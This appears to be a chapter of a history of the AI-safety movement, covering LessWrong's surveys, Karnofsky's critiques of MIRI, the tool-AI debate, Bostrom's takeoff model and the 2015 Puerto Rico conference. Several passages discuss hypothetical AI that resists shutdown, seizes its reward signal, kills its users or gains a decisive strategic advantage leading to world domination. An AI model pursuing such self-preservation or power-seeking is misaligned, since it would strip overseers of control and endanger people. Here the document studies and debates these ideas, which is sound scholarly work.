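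Alexander's tests of calibration gave little reason to trust those conclusions more than anyone else's. A well-calibrated person is right about half the time when she says she is 50 per cent sure. In 2011 readers did fairly well on the date of Newton's *Principia*. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes, who originated the probability theory they admired, was born. People who were about 50 per cent sure were right only 17 per cent of the time, and the roughly 210 most experienced members did no better. One question can mislead everyone in the same way, so this is weak evidence about their reasoning in general, but calibration is one of the few skills LessWrong tried to teach that a survey can test.

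Few people who agreed with the mission gave money to support it. In 2014 at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing to MIRI and CFAR. Respondents still gave an average of $512, or about $517,000 from 1,011 people, so a small minority gave almost all of the money. In 2013 about a third of respondents who reported their giving called themselves effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They gave the two organisations an average of $800, compared with $53 for everyone else, and so supplied nearly 90 per cent of the total.

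Most readers, then, did not give up much for the leaders' priorities. The institute didn't need them to, since Yudkowsky had always planned to rely on a small share of his readers and a few large donors. By that standard, LessWrong worked well. But it did not obviously draw in AI researchers. About 40 respondents worked in AI in 2011 and about 40 in 2014, although many of the students had yet to choose a career.

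### Ahmed and colleagues on how the beliefs spread

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the later and much larger community that grew partly out of LessWrong. They examined its "epistemic culture", meaning the habits and institutions by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They first traced the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, which had brought several groups together, and then looked at how people develop these ideas and pass them on through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

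These activities can reinforce one another. A forum post might persuade a student that AI may come soon, a career adviser might steer her towards safety research, and a prize might pay for her first paper, which others cite on the forum as a sign that the field is serious. According to the notice for a talk on the research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), members have also spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on debates about AI. DeepMind is an early example of this spread. The host of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, says the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

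Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth and chose not to examine parallel ones in the same way. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also have conferences, mentors, forecasts and prizes, and they too recruit students by telling them that the problem is urgent. Without a comparison, it's hard to say whether AI safety depends on such things more than other fields do. Explaining how a belief spreads also doesn't show that it's false. This belief was older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on the study, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine".

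The podcast host also says that much of the field is rooted in American hostility to China. That may be true of some later arguments about an AI race, but not of the field's origins, since Yudkowsky's 1999 plan included moving the project to China if American regulators got in the way.

LessWrong's members had faced suspicions of groupthink long before this study. When the commenter complained in 2011 that only 16.5 per cent of readers put AI first, another replied that people would probably have taken 83.5 per cent as proof of groupthink. That is a fair point, and the low figure is evidence against the idea that the community believed whatever its founder told it. It is weaker evidence about the committed minority, who gave the money, ran the workshops and were more likely to agree with him.

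Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* offers a milder criticism, that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who don't already agree, which the Singularity Institute had little of in its first decade. In March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. It had also withheld almost all of its technical research from 2005 to 2007, partly for fear of helping someone else build AI sooner. Withholding the research was reasonable given the institute's beliefs, but it left a sceptical donor with little to judge the institute by except its essays.

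## A funder's rejection in 2012 and change of mind in 2016

Holden Karnofsky had read most of those essays before he advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute. He helped run GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but that he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

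He kept looking, and in February 2011 he interviewed the institute's staff and asked for a list of everything they were doing. The first item in the notes (Karnofsky 2011) was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition.

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. He concluded that donors would probably help the institute's own mission more by withholding money than by giving it. He expected its work to make no difference, but thought that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk of extinction.

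### A Friendly design that nobody can test

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superhuman AI with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish proofs of security that turn out to contain a mistake or to use the wrong definition of "secure".

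In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. He said he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. The second condition concedes a good deal to Karnofsky, who had complained that the institute's plan left no room for a wrong guess.

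Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but he argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that not trying was worse, because disaster would then be almost certain. If he was right about that, the 90 per cent counts against the institute only if there is a safer way to build advanced AI, and Karnofsky thought there was.

### AI as a tool

Karnofsky suggested that people could build AGI to work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow, change or ignore. He called this kind of program a tool. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and then displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out.

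Since almost all existing software can run as a tool, he thought people should expect the same of AGI. A tool AGI would have no wants, and so no reason to trick anyone. People could also use it to study how to make an agent safe, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He was bothered that the institute had published practically nothing on the idea and seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent.

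Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded safe only because it was in English, and that nobody could write the program without solving most of the problems that arise with an agent. One of these problems is how to search for plans. A computer can easily check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to find a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner for real-world problems could not look at every plan either, so its advice would depend partly on the shortcuts in its search as well as on what the user wanted.

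The tool's plans may also be hard to explain. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may be unable to check that a DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer. Programmers could tell the tool to prefer plans whose results the user predicts correctly, but this can go wrong too. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost.

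In the comments, Karnofsky tried to be more exact. He proposed that AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, should compute its best policy, print the policy in readable form, answer questions about the effects, and do nothing else. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its sensor inputs by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows what any of them represents, so there would be nothing readable to print. AIXI also can't pursue a goal in the outside world, only a pattern in its own inputs, and he said nobody knew how to change that even for a very simple simulated world.

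Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he routinely writes a program to answer a question and then, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this point. He thought a team reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such people.

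Yudkowsky showed that a tool isn't safe by definition, but he did not show that it is as dangerous as an agent, and he said in the comments that he did not completely deny a difference. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would be catastrophic, and that a project uses 1,000 plans. An agent has about a 10 per cent chance of carrying out at least one catastrophic plan. With a tool, people review every plan first. If they catch nine out of ten bad plans, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. If they catch only half because they understand the plans poorly, it is about 5 per cent. A tool's advantage would therefore shrink as its plans became harder to understand.

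### A narrow scenario

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Friendliness might also develop alongside intelligence, since programmers judged a system such as Siri by how helpful it was. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

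Muehlhauser answered with a broader argument, which he had outlined with Christiano, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds but should start now because it may take a long time. This argument doesn't depend on an AI that rewrites itself. Even without one, he wrote, computers might become powerful enough for AI long before anyone wrote the software. Once the software existed, the number of such machines could grow from one to ten billion as fast as people could copy the program.

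This is a better argument than the one Karnofsky had attacked, since it holds even if Hanson is right about takeoff. But it is a weaker reason to fund the Singularity Institute. Only a few people were trying to prove things about self-modifying AI, but once the institute described its job as hosting experts on the whole problem of AI risk, a donor could reasonably ask whether a university or an AI company would do that job better.

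### What the institute conceded

Karnofsky also criticised the institute itself. He thought it had few impressive endorsements, set itself no tests it could fail, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009, it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the institute had published. He agreed that its arguments were often vague, that it lacked endorsements and had not tried hard to get them, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality. He did not concede the points about tool AI and the narrow scenario. He defended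 the time spent on blogs and conferences by saying that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to find supporters first.

He also said that the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked regularly. It had won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had published a strategic plan and begun monthly updates. Many of the improvements came from asking experts or reading ordinary manuals on running a nonprofit. When Muehlhauser took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded either.

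The institute then moved closer to what Karnofsky had said it should do. By October 2013, when he met its leaders again, it had changed its name to MIRI and was running research workshops. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of that meeting, mentions a mathematical result by Christiano from one of these workshops.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. Both he and the institute's leaders disagreed. Karnofsky rejected all such reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, and observed that Yudkowsky did too. Muehlhauser gave the advocates' usual answer, that the probability was not tiny. The supporters seem to have relied on the argument more than the leaders did. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met agreed with much of his criticism and donated mainly because of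 this argument.

He advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund for later use, arguing that a group doesn't deserve support just because it is the only one working on a cause. Although he turned down the institute and its theory in 2012, he wrote that reducing such risks was a promising area for philanthropy and that he would investigate it.

### Three criteria for choosing a cause

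Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, continued the investigation. It judged causes by how many people a problem affects and how deeply (importance), how little others are doing about it (neglectedness), and how much difference further work could make (tractability).

Advocates had already argued that unaligned AI was the most important problem in the world and that few people were working on it. A donor who used all three criteria could also compare AI risk with malaria or prison reform.

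One way to make the comparison exact is to multiply the size of the problem by the percentage increase in spending that a gift provides, and by the share of the problem that each extra 1 per cent of spending would solve. The table shows the first two steps with invented numbers, including a 10 per cent chance of very powerful AI within 20 years and a 2 per cent chance that such AI, if it comes, kills all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016.

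| | AI risk | A disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 15 million | 10 million |
| Current spending a year | $10 million | $3 billion |
| Increase from a gift of $1 million | 10% | 0.03% |
| Expected deaths multiplied by the increase | 1.5 million | about 3,300 |

With a 10 per cent chance of such AI within 20 years, and without counting any future people, the two problems are about the same size. But the gift goes about 450 times further on AI because so few others fund it, so AI risk would be the better choice unless it were more than 450 times less tractable than the disease. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the gift would go about 45 times further on AI. At one in 10,000, the disease would be the better choice if both problems were equally tractable.

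Karnofsky's rough impression in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take measures to prevent one. He also worried that authoritarians or terrorists might deliberately misuse AI, a risk Yudkowsky and Bostrom had said much less about.

### A 10 per cent chance by 2036

The date came from a companion post. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three more specific tests, any one of which would be enough:

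- AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change.
- AI could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, or over half of its wages, in 2016, at about the cost of human workers.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, causes such a change directly.

He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a figure of at least 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036.

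The definition of transformative AI is deliberately broad. It doesn't require consciousness or the ability to match people at everything, so it is easier to satisfy than most definitions of human-level AI. But this breadth makes the 10 per cent estimate less useful for judging the risk of an accident. Karnofsky thought only some kinds of transformative AI could cause a catastrophic accident, and AI used for surveillance might transform the world without any machine being capable of escaping human control.

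His evidence was mostly private. He cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most cited authors gave a median date of 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, but he suspected most of them had answered without much thought. They might also have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field. He gave more weight to long conversations about recent progress with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, in which they tried to list the main technical problems still to solve. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he acknowledged they were not a representative sample.

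Outsiders could not check those conversations, and friends from one movement may share its blind spots. Still, 10 per cent is a modest claim, because anyone rejecting it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that no such AI would arrive by 2036. Karnofsky had found no systematic argument for that much confidence.

He called a 20-year timeline "urgent" because philanthropists can take decades to build up a field. His argument is similar to Yudkowsky's about lead time, but it doesn't involve an AI takeoff within hours.

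### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in September 2016, he described how his views had changed on three subjects: the importance of AI risk, the promise of effective altruism's people and ideas, and how much weight to give to measurable results and feedback. The third change helps explain his reversal, because in 2012 he had criticized the institute for having no way to find out whether it was succeeding. By 2016 he was willing to support groups largely for their leadership and mission, which he thought philanthropists had to do when building a new field.

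Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been tractability. He used to think that by the time transformative AI arrived, it would work so differently that current research would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if there is a real chance of such AI within 20 years, because the methods of 2016 might then still be in use. He had also talked to more researchers about problems they could already work on. One example he gave was an agent that learns by maximising a reward. If it became capable enough, it might seize control of its reward signal and avoid being shut down. Karnofsky now shared a worry about agents that Yudkowsky had illustrated with nearly the same example in 2012, when he wrote that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

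Other people also influenced him. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) partly credits the Future of Life Institute, whose research grants Open Philanthropy helped fund in 2015.

### The first large grants

Open Philanthropy planned to commit more senior staff time to AI in 2016 than to any other cause. That August it gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. It also gave MIRI $500,000.

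In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 10 per cent estimate, was working there by then. The grant is hard to justify on the grounds that OpenAI was neglected, because its backers had already promised $1 billion, to which $30 million would add only 3 per cent. A board seat at a leading AI company could still be worth that much to a funder who wanted to influence how the company handled safety. But the money also helped OpenAI try to build AGI, and Karnofsky had warned the year before that people in this field could easily do harm while trying to do good.

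## Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico conference, 2014–2015

While Karnofsky was changing his mind, in 2014 and 2015, AI risk reached the newspapers, several famous physicists and many computer science professors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest statement of the case, and set out the arguments that he, Yudkowsky and others had been developing for fifteen years. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

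### Urgency without a date

Bostrom declined to say when superintelligence would arrive. He wrote, in a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict its date precisely. He dropped the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations, and put little weight on curves of accelerating economic growth.

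In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that two decades is a "sweet spot" for people predicting radical change, because it is near enough to hold an audience and far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He thought the median estimates from his own survey with Müller gave too little probability to later arrival dates. He was too cautious about Go, where he thought programs might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

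The urgency came from what he expected to happen after human-level AI, whenever that was:

1. A machine that reaches human level will probably become superintelligent soon afterwards.
2. The first project to get there may pull so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
3. The machine could have almost any goal, however intelligent it is.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources, improve itself and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.
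5. People therefore need a reliable way to control it before it exists, and finding one may take decades.

Bostrom called the third step the orthogonality thesis and the fourth instrumental convergence. Burden and colleagues show why a more modest goal may not help. If programmers tell a machine to make exactly a million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it keeps counting them and may turn the whole planet into counting equipment.

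Two advocates made Yudkowsky's argument about lead time in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did and did not think it likely within twenty years, but they wanted more research because they thought a good outcome would take "several decades of research and coordination effort". Their case depended heavily on that estimate, which was harder to check than a forecast of computing speeds because nobody had solved a comparable problem.

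Bostrom used the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to illustrate the need to prepare. A large automatic sell order set off a chain of trades between fast trading programs, and about a trillion dollars of value briefly disappeared. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the futures contract at the centre of the crash. Trading restarted five seconds later, and prices soon began to recover. Bostrom concluded that when events move too fast for people to react, the safety mechanism has to be in place already. He acknowledged that the programs were not very intelligent and posed a quite different kind of threat. American exchanges had also been able to learn from an earlier disaster, adopting circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, whereas Bostrom feared that with superintelligence there would be no such chance.

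### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran in 2014, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers use these terms differently. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years, could be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

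In a moderate takeoff, people have some time to respond, though not enough to be confident of responding well. In a fast takeoff, they can rely only on earlier preparations. A blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes Bostrom's warning about a fast takeoff: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

He modelled the speed with a formula:

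rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the higher it is, the more effort each gain takes.

Suppose, in invented units, that a new AI has an intelligence of 1. Its human developers supply 9 units of effort, and the AI supplies effort equal to its intelligence. Optimisation power, the total effort, therefore starts at 10. If recalcitrance is also 10, intelligence at first rises by 1 unit a year. Once intelligence passes 9, the AI does more than half of the work of improving itself. Bostrom called this point the crossover. The table shows what happens next at different levels of recalcitrance.

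| Recalcitrance | Time to crossover | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 | Bostrom's term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant at 10 | 5.9 years | 24 years | 46 years | Slow |
| Constant at 1 | 7 months | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | Moderate |
| Constant at 0.001 | 5 hours | 21 hours | 40 hours | Fast |
| Starts at 1 and rises in proportion to intelligence | 2.7 years | 78 years | 957 years | Slow |

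The formula allows for all three speeds, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on evidence about recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom offered several reasons why recalcitrance might be low for AI. Programmers might be missing only one insight. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. He also expected the effort put into improving AI to rise, first because success would attract investors and then because the machine would work on itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

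Grace did not think the argument held. She found its most controversial step to be the claim that crossover is close to human level, or that progress is already explosive before crossover. She asked how much Google gains from its own search engine. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, making searches 10 per cent faster saves them only 0.05 per cent of their time, so this kind of feedback takes a long time to matter. A commenter on her post added that developers would probably have already used the cheap hardware and the text of the internet to get the machine to human level. That is a good objection to two of Bostrom's reasons, unless a machine below some threshold can't use such resources at all.

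Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, went further and tried to refute the argument. He pointed out that Bostrom had given no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, and showed that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear instead of explosive, as in the table's last row. He complained that Bostrom had not considered this. But according to Grace's summary, Bostrom did expect diminishing returns from several ways of raising intelligence, eventually including improvements to brain emulations. Benthall and Bostrom disagreed about whether those returns would set in before superintelligence or well after it.

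Benthall argued that limits on self-improvement would set in early, at least for prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't improve beyond perfection, and hardware limits speed. A machine can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which it can't collect merely by rewriting its own code. These limits are real, but he did not show that they are near human ability. A machine could be far from perfectly accurate and still predict much better than any person. His argument is stronger for a machine that improves itself in isolation than for one with money, laboratories and an internet connection.

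### From a lead to control of the world

Bostrom then argued that a fast takeoff could lead to a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives his definition as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination".

An ordinary lead of a few months can become overwhelming in a fast takeoff but hardly matters in a slow one. In the worked example, a second project is identical to the first but starts six months later. When the leader reaches an intelligence of 1,000, its rival is at about 951 if recalcitrance is 10, and about 603 if it is 1. If recalcitrance is 0.001, the leader gets there in 40 hours, before the rival has begun.

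In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), readers estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even that gain would leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to conquer anyone. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise.

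One reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, as a precedent suggesting that a small group with better technology can win. Others answered that diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local people had fought on the Spanish side. A later commenter replied that an AI might find human allies too. The precedent shows that a small force can win by exploiting its enemies' divisions, but the Spaniards' advantage came partly from luck, which no project could plan on.

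In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the earlier assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This is a fair criticism of arguments that equate the two, because a machine that understands a factory perfectly still has to build it or persuade someone else to.

Bostrom was mainly writing about the first project to build a superintelligence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes how people have since used similar reasoning to argue that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. They treat the prospect of a decisive advantage, which Bostrom had presented as a danger, as a reason to hurry.

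### Children playing with a bomb

The book's images reached far more people than its formula. It opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg, and the few who stay behind find that taming is hard to study without an owl. The fable illustrates both the argument about lead time and Legg's objection that people may learn little about safety before they have a machine to work on.

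The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports two more comparisons. Bostrom compared people with gorillas, close relatives of ours whose survival now depends largely on us. He also wrote that, facing an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The children have little idea when it will go off, but they can hear a faint ticking if they hold it to their ears. In the fuller passage on Quotewise, he adds that humanity is not ready for superintelligence and will not be for a long time.

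Bostrom's bomb metaphor conveys urgency without giving a date, as his argument required. But it also suggests that the bomb already exists and that a timer is running, and he had argued for neither claim. His opening chapter describes essentially all the AI systems then in use as narrow. A reader who remembered only the ticking could easily think he had predicted superintelligence within a few years.

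The image is also more hopeless than it first appears. Chace, in *Book review Superintelligence*, quotes the next part, in which a sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and find the nearest adult. Bostrom then explained that this won't work because there are many children, each with a trigger, and no adult. He therefore wanted people to use whatever time they had to work on the problem of control, rather than give up the technology, as Joy had concluded they should.

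In *Letter from Utopia*, an interviewer asked Bostrom how *Superintelligence* could both sound a public alarm and recommend calm, careful long-term planning. The two are consistent if a problem is both serious and slow to solve, but newspaper coverage over the next few months showed that it is difficult to convey both in a headline.

### Hawking and Musk

The public phase had begun in spring 2014, shortly before the book appeared, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article with Stuart Russell, prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply,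 "Call us when you get here," but they thought people were doing more or less that with AI.

The comparison with aliens is a good argument against the idea that a danger decades away can wait. But it assumes that superintelligence is coming, which sceptics disputed. The aliens in the comparison have announced their arrival, and nobody had received such a message about superintelligence.

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at MIT that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". In November, in an Edge.org comment that soon disappeared, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Bostrom had avoided setting any such deadline. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, collects some of the best-known warnings, including Hawking's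 that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and Gates's remark that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. That is a good reason to give little weight to Musk's five-year estimate, since judging how fast the field is moving takes some knowledge of it. It is a weaker objection to the general argument, which Russell, a leading AI researcher, had endorsed. But newspapers quoted the famous people, which made it easy to dismiss the subject as a worry of outsiders.

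### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, tried to involve AI researchers. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with money from Tallinn. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people could speak frankly.

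The Puerto Rico conference drew people who built AI, whereas the Singularity Summits had drawn the public and investors. *Slides online from The Future of AI* lists Musk, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind among the guests, and notes that the institute did not announce the event until it was over. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) reports that Musk went on stage on the Sunday afternoon to discuss an intelligence explosion.

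Most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an article that Pressenza republished. The institute had chosen the guests, so their guesses are weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected. The article uses the date to argue, as Bostrom would have, that it would be prudent to start safety research now because it might take decades.

Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter asking for more research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the letter as a call for the "robust and beneficial development" of AI. An accompanying list of research priorities covered unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, as well as the long-term control of very capable machines. The letter itself did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

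A "robust" system keeps working properly when conditions change, and a "beneficial" one does people some good. No engineer would object to either goal. People could therefore sign the letter without endorsing the controversial argument in Bostrom's book about a future in which machines take over the world.

The mild wording brought in thousands of signatures, including some from people who disagreed with Bostrom, such as Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. The wording also made safety look like an ordinary part of AI research, so a young researcher could apply for a grant on robustness without telling her department that she was trying to prevent human extinction.

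But the letter left out the claim that made the book urgent. A government could follow its recommendations by spending its whole safety budget on self-driving cars. A signatory might expect superintelligence in 20 years or never, and a takeoff lasting an afternoon or a century. The number of signatures is therefore evidence that researchers wanted reliable AI, but almost no evidence that they shared Bostrom's fears. Journalists who cited the letter as a warning about killer robots were attributing the book's claims to it.

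In May 2023, many leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed its signatories to a view about the danger, which the 2015 letter had avoided doing.

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) objected that people, including those behind the book and the letter, had treated the risk as a technical problem instead of a political one. He imagined an economy in which programmers can give machines exactly the intended goals and competition favours the fastest-growing companies. Most people may end up worse off there even though each machine serves its company perfectly. Pueyo's scenario assumes extremely weak governments, but it shows that the phrase "what we want" doesn't specify who "we" are.

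### Musk's ten million dollars

Within days of the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. That was a hundred times Thiel's 2006 gift to the Singularity Institute, though Google had paid sixty times as much for DeepMind. About 300 teams applied for funding. In July 2015 the institute announced grants totaling roughly $7 million to 37 projects, with some of the money from Open Philanthropy.

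The average grant was a little under $200,000. Much of the money went to university researchers, for projects such as Russell's on how machines could learn what people value. The largest award, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy, with Bostrom as its director. MIRI and AI Impacts also received grants. The programme therefore funded both the people who had made the original case and academics who had never belonged to their circle.

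Yudkowsky had expected an offer of $100 million to attract a thousand opportunistic proposals. The Future of Life Institute offered $10 million and received nearly a third as many applications. Some applicants may well have relabelled work they already planned to do. But the grants gave established researchers a reason to think about the problem and made it respectable to say they were doing so, which Yudkowsky's own institute had not managed in fifteen years.

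Tegmark described the effort as a race. In The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, he said that people's wisdom in managing AI had to keep ahead of the technology's growing power, and complained that nearly all the resources went into the power. On this view, the date of superintelligence matters less than whether wisdom or power is growing faster, and $10 million was enough to make a visible difference to the work on wisdom because it had so little funding.

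### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In 2015 he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively.

The joke depends on takeoff being gradual. A colony on Mars would fill up slowly, so the settlers could notice that houses were getting scarce and respond long before anyone died of overcrowding. If superintelligence arrives just as gradually, waiting is sensible. Russell later changed the comparison, supposing that humanity was already working on a plan to move everyone to Mars and nobody had considered what they would breathe. The settlers would die on the first day unless they solved that problem before leaving.

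Each analogy shows only what would follow if AI resembled the situation it describes, so neither is evidence about AI. Which one fits better depends largely on how fast takeoff would be and how much people could learn along the way. Russell's also assumes that engineers know what human lungs need. Ng could fairly reply that AI safety researchers in 2015 did not yet know what the AI they were preparing for would look like, which is why he thought they could do little useful work.

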